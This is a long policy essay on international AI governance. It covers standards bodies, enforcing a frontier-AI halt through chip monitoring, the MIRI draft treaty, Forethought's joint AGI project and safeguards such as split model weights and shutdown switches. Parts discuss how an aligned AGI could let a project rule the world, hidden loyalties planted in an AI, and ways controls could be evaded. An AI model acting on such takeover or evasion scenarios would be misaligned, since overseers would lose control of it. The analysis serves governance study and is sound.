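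European standards can have a more direct legal effect. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee that writes standards for the AI Act. If the European Commission accepts a standard, high-risk AI systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee, 55 per cent of them from companies and consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members came from American companies.

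These are shares of the committee's members, not of the votes. National organisations vote on the final text, and the Commission can refuse to give it legal effect. In 2022 the EU changed its law so that national standards organisations, rather than companies, make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. But the drafters can still influence the law by being late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready.

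A country can ignore an international standard, though trade law makes this harder. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A government that uses a different standard may have to explain why the international one would be ineffective or inappropriate.

The leading developers may soon have a standards body of their own. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include defining how companies report incidents. Governments have no role in the reported plan, whereas ISO gives each country on the committee a vote. The concern about companies writing the rules at the ITU applies at least as much to this body.

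### Can voters remove the people in charge?

One argument for leaving AI rules to national governments, as Kratsios wants, is that voters can remove national leaders but cannot directly remove international officials. In the United States, for example, voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to improve the chances of AI legislation from January, despite possible resistance from the White House.

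But governments can change it. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. In April 2002, after a campaign led by the US, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

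These cases give less reason to fear that international officials could defy every government, and more reason to fear that powerful members could capture the bodies those officials run. Officials who can lose their jobs for displeasing a powerful member have good reason to avoid doing so. Secure terms would make them more independent, but also harder to remove if they abused their position.

National elections also give people in other countries no say. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, but their government can restrict the chips and models available to most of the rest. A French company that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 could not vote against the decision. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their own leader, and the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2.

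Many governments have little say in the rules either. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only seven countries, all rich, belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred belonged to none. For a country outside those initiatives, one vote in a global body would be an improvement, even if the body's officials were hard to remove.

The argument from elections is therefore strongest against giving an international body direct power over citizens or companies in a working democracy, because voters there would lose some control over who makes the rules. The argument is a poor defence of present arrangements, because American and Chinese decisions affect billions of people who have no vote in either country.

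### How they compare

No global body in the table below owns a frontier model or runs the data centres used to train one. The main danger of entrenchment now comes from companies that have both models and compute, and from governments that can take control of those companies or dictate how people use their models. A new global body would belong nearer the top of the table if it could decide who receives chips or who may train a model.

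| Institution | Control of AI | Coercive power | Accountability | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Own the models and much of the compute | Can cut off customers, but cannot fine or arrest anyone | Boards, shareholders, courts and regulators; some founders hold most of the votes | Customers can switch while rivals remain close |
| US government | Can restrict chips, models and contracts | Very strong | American voters, Congress and courts | Hard for American companies, and for countries that need American chips |
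| Chinese government | Can direct companies and restrict what models say | Very strong at home | Communist Party leaders, with no competitive national elections | Hard for Chinese companies and citizens; easier for foreign customers |
| European Union | Sets conditions for access to its market | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | European Parliament, member governments and EU courts | Companies can leave the market, and countries can leave the EU |
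| ISO, ITU, CEN and CENELEC | Write definitions, tests and technical requirements | None directly, but laws and contracts can make standards compulsory | National standards organisations or governments | Easy in law, but costly for exporters |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | None | UN General Assembly | Any country can ignore them |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate | None | Inspections under agreements, with penalties left to others | Member states and a board of 35 of them | States can leave, though withdrawal may bring sanctions |
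| UN Security Council | None now, but it could order controls | Sanctions and armed force, through member states | Ten members face election by the Assembly; five are permanent | The UN Charter has no exit clause |

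## Test the hardest cases: enforcing a halt and building advanced AI jointly

Two kinds of proposal would give an international body direct control over frontier AI. The first would halt frontier AI for years and stop anyone who tried to break the halt. The second would have several governments build the most advanced AI together.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, argues for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026). Sanders thought the slowdown AI companies were proposing did not go far enough.

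### How a pause could lead to a police state

In an online debate about pausing AI in September 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause could end in worldwide tyranny. He meant a pause that has no fixed end date and delays advanced AI by more than ten years. A short pause might turn into a long one. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause could grow longer in the same way if developers had to prove their systems safe before it ended, because nobody knows how to prove that.

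Barnett thought a long pause would need a very strong global authority, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though the reward for defecting there is much smaller. Some countries might refuse to join a pause, and the others might have to go to war with them.

The authority would also have to watch more and more people as AI became cheaper to train. One estimate puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and a person of 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds:

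10¹⁵ calculations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ calculations

Barnett inferred that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about that much computation, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price was falling, and researchers were finding ways to train models with less computation. Stopping that research would mean policing small experiments and published papers, which most people consider free speech. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence showed that.

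Nora Belrose, another participant, doubted that countries would ever agree on a global pause. She thought the government needed to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She left the details to Barnett and a third participant, Quintin Pope, and wrote more about how a pause might end. If chip performance for the price kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. Lifting the pause all at once would then let a few developers leap ahead, concentrating power after the halt instead of during it. Ending the pause gradually or banning better chips would reduce this danger, but the authorities would have to enforce the chip ban too.

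Pope thought AI tends to centralise power with or without a pause, because its owners can control it far more completely than anyone controls a person, and because only rich organisations can build the best systems. He did not oppose all regulation. He argued that pausing every leading company would probably spread power out by letting others catch up, while pausing only half of them would help the other half pull ahead.

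He worried more about an approval panel with wide discretion. Political factions would fight to control it, and the panel would have a strong incentive never to accept that anyone had made AI safe, because accepting it would end the panel's power. He wanted such a panel to decide only on narrow, measurable safety grounds. That limit would help in a body of any size, but the people who choose the measurements would still have a lot of power.

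### Why enforcement might stay limited

A halt would not need to involve ordinary people at first. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three Berkeley professors, explains that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German firm for mirrors. Governments could learn a lot by watching a few factories and the largest data centres.

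Smaller data centres are harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure a data centre's size in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They think a site with 100,000 of these chips would be easy to find, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

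Arms control is another reason to doubt that a halt must lead to world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the countries that own them still govern themselves. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* questions how much the treaty achieved and gives more credit to American promises to defend allies.

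That record is reassuring about tyranny, but much less so about a halt. Nuclear inspections could stay fairly mild partly because the world survived their failures. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. Governments that shared this belief would struggle to accept the gaps that nuclear inspectors tolerate, and would keep trying to close them.

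Countries have also restricted human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without a global police force. After a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. But those bans have lasted decades at most, and breaking them would not make a country rich. The treaty against germ weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it.

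Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the 2023 debate, replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. This is persuasive for democracies in normal times, but less so for governments that already watch their citizens closely or for a frightened public after a disaster.

A temporary pause avoids much of the problem, because governments could end it while dangerous training still needs large data centres. How long that remains true depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

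### How monitoring could spread

Because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third of the size each year to keep the same level of protection, as Scher and colleagues point out. If N₀ is the number of chips that a dangerous model needs when the halt begins, the number after t years is:

N = N₀ ÷ 3ᵗ

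Suppose a dangerous model initially needs 100,000 H100s. The table compares how quickly that number would fall at the historical rate and at a much slower rate, where it is divided by only 1.3 each year. The starting figure and the slower rate are invented.

| Years into the halt | Chips needed at the historical rate | Chips needed at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 59,000 |
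| 4 | 1,200 | 35,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 15 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 7,000 |

At the historical rate, inspectors can probably find every dangerous cluster for about two years. They would be looking for clusters of 15 chips after eight years and two chips after ten. A small company could afford 15 chips, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If chips also kept improving at the rate Belrose described, the number would drop below 16 after just over six years. At the slower rate, a dangerous cluster would still be a sizeable data centre after a decade.

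Barnett's argument is therefore strong if research continues as before, and much weaker if research slows. Even without a ban on research, a halt would slow it by some unknown amount, because investors would put their money elsewhere and researchers could not test their ideas on larger models.

Governments could slow research further by restricting it, but then they would have to monitor people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the companies' technical staff would be intrusive but limited, while monitoring everyone with basic knowledge would look much more like the police state that Barnett fears. Scher and colleagues call monitoring home computers "certainly not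 morally desirable", and they want to restrict research early so that nobody needs to do it.

The three Berkeley professors suggest changing the chips instead, which they call a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and start making chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would then have less reason to monitor what people did with the new chips. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training became more efficient. Governments would still need to count and phase out the old chips, and to stop the owners of the approved models from becoming privileged monopolists.

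Delaying a halt could make it more intrusive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. Amodei's September 2026 essay did not include a waiting period, but its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would make companies wait before using each new model to help build the next. If existing models can do much of the research needed to build more advanced ones, enforcing a halt means checking what people use them for, which comes closer to Thiel's fear of a state that monitors every keystroke.

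### What the draft halt agreement would allow

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. Their paper includes a draft treaty. They call its numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

| Subject | What the draft provides |
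|---|---|
| Control (Article III) | The United States and China form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and can add members. Each can veto decisions of a technical body |
| Training (Article IV) | Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Chips (Articles V–VII) | Owners keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors check its use |
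| Research (Articles VIII–IX) | Members stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or help people evade inspection |
| Inspections (Article X) | A member must open a suspected site within 24 hours, if the Council agrees to the inspection by consensus |
| Force (Article XII) | Members may sabotage, seize or attack AI facilities as a last resort, including those of non-members |
| Amendments (Article XIV) | A change takes effect once every Council member agrees |
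| Leaving (Article XV) | A member gives 12 months' notice, then gives up or disables its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |

The limits would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would need about a week of training to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models. But 10²⁴ is also the amount of computation Barnett thought might eventually be enough for human-level AI, so the training limit would not stay effective for long without the restrictions on research.

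The technical body's officials would be poorly placed to take over. They would own no models and command no army, and the Council could dismiss their director-general. In an emergency the director-general could tighten the limits alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. The Council would be much more powerful. The draft's inspection methods include a device that would let the Council switch chips off remotely.

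The draft treaty puts the United States and China in charge of this body from the start, so they would hardly need to capture it. Other members would face the strictest rules. They could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but could not stop the two governments from rewriting the treaty. Inspections of suspected sites need consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. Cheating would still be risky, because each would have inspectors at declared facilities as well as its own spies and satellites.

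Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement could work without both countries, and that both would have great influence whatever its text said. That is a fair reason to give the two countries vetoes over their own commitments, but it does not explain why other members should have no vote on amendments that bind them.

The article on force has serious safeguards. Except in emergencies, a state would first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, use proportionate force and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not use an attack to take territory or change a government. But the attacking state would judge for itself whether its evidence was credible. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the attacker would have less to prove.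 The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Powerful states already attack weapons programmes without such a treaty, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The draft's limits might restrain some attacks but make others easier to justify, because members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the conditions.

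The rules on leaving are the most troubling part. A country could withdraw, but it would lose most of the hardware needed to develop AI independently and could not buy more from members. This is understandable, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb. But leaving is one of the main ways to stop an international body that has gone wrong, and under this draft, probably only the United States and China could refuse to hand over their chips. Every other member would rely on them to behave well for as long as the halt lasted, and the treaty has no end date.

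Governments could also use the treaty as a pretext for repression at home. Each would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish banned work, which could include teaching or publishing. An autocrat could use that agency against scientists whose work had nothing to do with superintelligence. The draft treaty offers protection and asylum to whistleblowers who report violations, but not to researchers whom their own government falsely accuses.

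Scher and colleagues accept that their draft creates some risk of authoritarianism, but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it. This is a serious argument, but it applies only if someone succeeds in controlling a superintelligence, and they mainly fear that nobody will. The draft would therefore remove a large danger of concentrated power only if superintelligence is both near and controllable. It would add a risk of permanent control by two governments whether or not those conditions hold. People who accept Scher and colleagues' estimate of the danger of extinction might reasonably choose the draft anyway, but to reduce that danger, not because the draft spreads power.

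### Why the first joint project might end up governing the world

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once there was a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, among other conditions. Others want governments to start a joint project without waiting for a halt. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen if such a project were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought calls the note a work in progress and its recommendations "weakly held".

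Somebody would have to decide whose instructions the AGI followed, and the obvious choice would be the project's governing board. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon have a superintelligence that nobody else could match. The project might use it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one, and would give up power only if it chose to.

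The people who could stop this depend on who runs the project:

| Who runs it | Who could stop the project from outside | Who could stop one leader from inside |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own government, which has police and soldiers | Directors and shareholders, whom the chief executive might outwit or ignore |
| One government | Other countries, by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips | That country's courts, legislature and voters |
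| A coalition of democracies | Fewer countries, because the coalition has more military power and may include the whole chip supply chain | The other member governments |

Forethought thinks a coalition could become a world government more easily than a single country could, but would be less likely to become a dictatorship, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought also prefers a government project to a private one, because companies have never had to govern political power and because a government would probably seize a successful private project in a hurry.

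The joint project would leave authoritarian countries out. The United States would probably refuse to give every country a say, and might build AGI alone instead. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project.

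Forethought also defends a limited coalition by comparing how many people each arrangement would represent. Replacing one ruler with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to the world's 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But this comparison doesn't measure how well people outside the coalition would be protected. Billions of them would have no vote in a body that might rule them, and would have to hope that its voters treated foreigners well.

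Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and believable promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project. Forethought does not explain how a project able to disarm every other country could make such promises believable. Outsiders would find them easier to believe if they kept something the project needed.

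### Test the assumptions about speed, concentration and alignment

Forethought's scenario requires AI to improve very fast for long enough to give the project an overwhelming lead. Automated research would have to greatly widen today's gap of a few months, and rivals could still react while the project built its factories and robots. Forethought accepts that progress may hit bottlenecks and that competitors may soon catch up, but argues that nobody can rule out a fast and lasting jump.

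The project must also be able to make this jump without much outside help. Today that would be hard, because advanced chips depend on companies in several countries, and each of those countries could refuse to cooperate. A coalition that included all of them would lose this outside check. It could create a similar check internally if each member could physically stop the project, for example by withholding chips or one part of the key needed to run the models. A vote on the board would be worth much less if the host country could take over the data centre.

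Britain largely lost access to an earlier joint project, the development of the atomic bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States agreed to work together on the bomb and never to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists joined the American project. Three years later, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which largely cut Britain off from the research, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Both countries were democracies and close allies, but the laboratories and factories were mostly in the United States.

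Finally, the developers must be able to align the AGI, so that it reliably pursues the goals they give it. If they failed, the AI would not obey the board, so the board's membership would hardly matter. Even if they succeeded, one member's engineers might give the AI a hidden loyalty to their own government, so every member would need its own experts with full access to the models and training records. A project controlled by one government would lack that check. Forethought's case for a coalition is therefore convincing only if the members can inspect the AI and stop it.

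The board would also need limits that a majority could not remove. If the AI obeyed every instruction from the board, a few governments acting together could use it to concentrate power, as a single president might. Developers could train it to refuse orders that broke the founding agreement, but whoever interpreted the agreement would then have great power.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have considered international ownership of a dangerous technology before. In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. The plan drew on a report by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, who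 had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The group thought inspection alone would fail because a country could secretly divert material from ordinary reactors. If only an international authority could do dangerous work, anyone else who did it would obviously be breaking the rules.

Baruch added that countries must not be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

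The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Soviet leaders expected America and its friends to have a majority in the new authority, which could then inspect Soviet industry and interfere in it. They were secretly working on their own bomb, and the American plan would have made them stop while the United States still had its weapons. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

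Historians still disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal. The plan may have failed mainly because of its timing. The Americans wanted proof of control before giving up their lead, but the Soviets would not accept control while the Americans were ahead. AI has the same problem, since the United States would risk being cheated if it stopped or shared its work first, and China would risk falling permanently behind if it opened its laboratories first.

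In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for opposing the First World War, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it rejected international control of atomic weapons. He later changed his mind. He had expected the alternative to be a much worse nuclear war, which has not happened so far.

The failure of the Baruch Plan also shows how hard it is to create a body that can coerce the strongest states. Baruch wanted to remove their veto over punishment, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The MIRI draft avoids that objection by giving vetoes to the United States and China, but this leaves smaller countries with little protection from either. Forethought would leave authoritarian rivals out of the project, but a rival that feared being ruled by the project would have strong reason to start its own. After rejecting the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union continued its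 own program and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

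## Check the votes, exits and time limits in a body's design

The Soviet Union expected America's friends to outvote it in the atomic authority Baruch proposed, so it had little reason to trust a promise to control atomic energy on everyone's behalf. Any charter can include such a promise. Whether a body would spread or concentrate power depends on its rules for votes, inspections, courts, withdrawal and expiry dates.

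### Who can pass or block a decision alone

Suppose that a body's five members share 100 votes. A has 40, B has 25, C has 15, D has 12 and E has 8. If a decision needs q votes and a member has w votes, then:

- the member can pass the decision alone if w ≥ q
- the member can block it alone if 100 − w < q, because the others together fall short

When a decision needs 51 votes, no member can pass or block it alone. A needs a partner, and the other four can overrule A with their 60 votes. Suppose the members then raise the threshold to 67 to protect the smaller countries. The other four can no longer pass a decision without A, so A now has a veto, although its share of the votes hasn't changed. A has this veto at any threshold above 60.

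| Votes needed | Who can pass a decision alone | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 67 | Nobody | A |
| 80 | Nobody | A and B |
| 93 | Nobody | Every member |

A member's share of the votes can also overstate its influence. At a threshold of 51, E's 8 votes never change the result, because every group that wins with E would also win without it. At 67 they can, because A and B together have 65 votes and need one more member.

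If A had 52 votes, it could pass or block anything at a threshold of 51. If the threshold were raised to 67, A would need allies to pass anything, but it could still block anything alone.

### How Intelsat's members renegotiated

The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in August 1964 to build the first global system of communications satellites. Under Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member's votes equalled its share of the costs:

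| Member | Votes (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten others | 5.7 |

The United States could therefore win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed another 12.5 votes on top of America's, or 73.5 in all. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. But for some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days. The United States could then win with the support of those three countries, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

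New members could take no more than 17 per cent of the votes, which kept the American share above half (61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6). The formula for the shares also helped the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that members estimated use of the system from international telephone traffic and also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

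The allies accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and the United States promised to renegotiate later, when the allies expected to be stronger. The agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent arrangements, but it stayed in force until those arrangements replaced it, so the United States lost nothing if the target was missed. The new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, more than three years late.

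It did reduce American power. The new rules, set out in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), capped any one board member at 40 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes and at least four board members. With 40 per cent, the United States would still have had a veto, just as A does at a threshold of 67, but a second rule let a decision pass if all but three board members supported it, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three other members on its side to block a decision.

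The United States had good reasons to honour its promise. It needed other countries to build ground stations, and it needed radio frequencies from an international body in which every country had one vote. Its partners could also leave Intelsat at three months' notice. A country that led a joint AGI project might need its partners less each year. If the interim deal lasted until everyone agreed on a replacement, that country would benefit from stalling. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

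### Fixed votes among democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership:

| Owners | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
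| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as changing the treaty, releasing a model or deciding what instructions the AI must refuse, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Forethought presents the other countries' narrow role as an advantage because it makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to stall.

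The details could weaken even that check. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If the project counted only voting shares, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that requirement out. The omission is probably an oversight in a document that Forethought calls work in progress, but in a real charter it would determine who controlled the AI.

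Forethought gives two reasons for using fixed, weighted votes. First, AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, so allocating votes by current population would reward the fastest-growing countries. Fixed votes remove that incentive. Second, if every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Weighted votes avoid this, but fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

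The most serious objection is that the founders have less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only realistic alternative to one nation making every decision. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Of the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing, half would be divided equally and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would own about 1 per cent of the project, though it has four times as many people as the United States. The draft mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, so India might have to join before it could vote.

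*lit review of some international organisations* describes how developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. A vote of all 193 UN members might not control AGI well, and the United States would be unlikely to join on those terms. But countries outside the project could have a say on a few matters without helping to run it. For example, the project promises not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, but its own members decide which countries are in good standing. Giving outsiders a vote on this would make the promise harder to withdraw.

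### Separate the rule makers, inspectors and judges

A group that writes the rules, inspects for breaches and judges the results can write a rule to catch a rival and then convict the rival of breaking it. The draft halt agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives most of these jobs to the Executive Council of the United States and China. The Council sets policy, approves inspections of suspected sites, may settle disputes and reviews members' attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

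*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and a separate way to settle disputes. The monitoring agency would still both set standards and check compliance. Separate bodies cost more and work more slowly, and they offer little protection if the same governments appoint all their leaders. To guard against this, Intelsat's 1971 agreement let the board choose the director general only with confirmation from an assembly in which each country had one vote.

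Countries could also do without a central inspectorate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause dangerous development. Nobody could capture the whole network by taking over one headquarters, but an institute might be lenient with its own country's companies.

Inspectors need limits because inspections can be used for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. AI inspectors would see valuable code and data. Under MIRI's draft, they might have to study it in person at the developer's secure site, while the developer supervised them and logged what they looked at. *Article IV* of an earlier version of the treaty, in If Anyone Builds It, forbids the inspecting agency from sharing information about a declared training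 run unless it finds a violation. Rules like these protect secrets, but inspectors will miss more violations if their access is limited.

A body that keeps details of models secret could still publish how many inspections it carried out in each country, how members voted and, in general terms, what inspectors found. Interpol withholds figures of this kind. Without them, nobody outside the body could tell whether inspectors were singling out one country. MIRI's draft would keep the details of model tests secret unless the director-general thought that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction. There are good reasons to hide a test that shows how to build a weapon, but this rule lets one official decide whether any of those details are released. If the body publishes more, though, countries may hide problems that they expect to appear in its reports.

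Courts can correct mistakes that a governance body won't admit. In 2001 the UN Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's freeze violated his rights. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it removed Kadi from the list in 2012, 11 years after adding him. Court review would be too slow to stop a dangerous training run, so an emergency order might have to take effect at once, with a judge reviewing it within days.

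### Let members leave and powers lapse

A right to leave protects members from a body that someone else has captured. Intelsat's terms were generous, since a departing member had to pay its debts and a share of the contracts already signed but kept its own equipment. Taiwan's government gave notice in September 1976 and had left by December.

Members could also build competing satellites without leaving. They had to consult Intelsat first, but it could only make recommendations. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Competition probably did more to limit Intelsat's power than any voting rule. Forethought's project would rule out most such competition, because members would need the project's permission to train a frontier model. Its draft treaty also has no article on leaving.

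A charter could require a departing member to return any models and chips the body had supplied but let it keep what it already owned. This would suit a standards body or a joint laboratory, but not a body enforcing a halt, since a country with large data centres could leave and start training the next day. MIRI's draft therefore makes departing members give up their large clusters, so leaving would give them little protection.

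An expiry date limits abuse of a power by forcing its supporters to win the argument for it again. A review date is much weaker. Members of MIRI's agreement would hold a review conference every three years, but the agreement would continue whatever they concluded. Forethought's draft sets a deadline for permanent arrangements of five years after the development of AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but has no rule for what happens if the members cannot agree. If the American share fell automatically to 40 per cent at the deadline, for example, the United States would have a reason to negotiate.

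Expiry dates don't always work as intended. The US Congress repeatedly renewed surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act before two of them lapsed in 2020. If one member can block renewal, it can end useful work, as Russia did with the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea.

### Apply the safeguards against AI-enabled coups

These rules wouldn't matter if the country hosting the data centres ignored them, so Forethought also wants to divide physical control of its proposed AGI project. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could run the model unless at least six of the nine founders agreed to decrypt the weights.

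This would make it harder for the United States to take the AGI for itself. But four founders could halt the project by refusing to cooperate, and one careless government might let hackers reach its switch. A host might also copy the weights while the model was running, or disable the switches on its own territory. Forethought accepts that splitting the weights may not be technically feasible.

Developers could also train the AI to refuse illegal orders, a safeguard that Forethought recommends for preventing coups within a country. *Treaty-Following AI* applies a similar idea to international agreements. A country's AI agents would obey its government except when an order would break a particular treaty. An international body could likewise use AI that refuses any order outside the body's charter, even one from its director.

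This is more promising for the body's own AI than for a member's armed forces. Every member could send experts to test the body's AI, but a government might not let foreigners examine its military systems. It could also switch to an AI without the restriction. Someone must also interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having the AI apply the ordinary rules of international law, or creating special tribunals, whose judges could become very powerful.

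Three other safeguards carry over fairly easily:

- **Shared access.** Forethought wants trusted outsiders to have the same access to powerful AI as the leaders of a company or government. In an international body, experts from each member could use whatever models its director used. More people could then steal or leak them, so Forethought would put military capabilities under several overseers instead of sharing them widely.
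- **Approval by several people.** Forethought suggests that orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could require several people's consent. A body could require officials from different countries to approve any order that affected a member's data centres.
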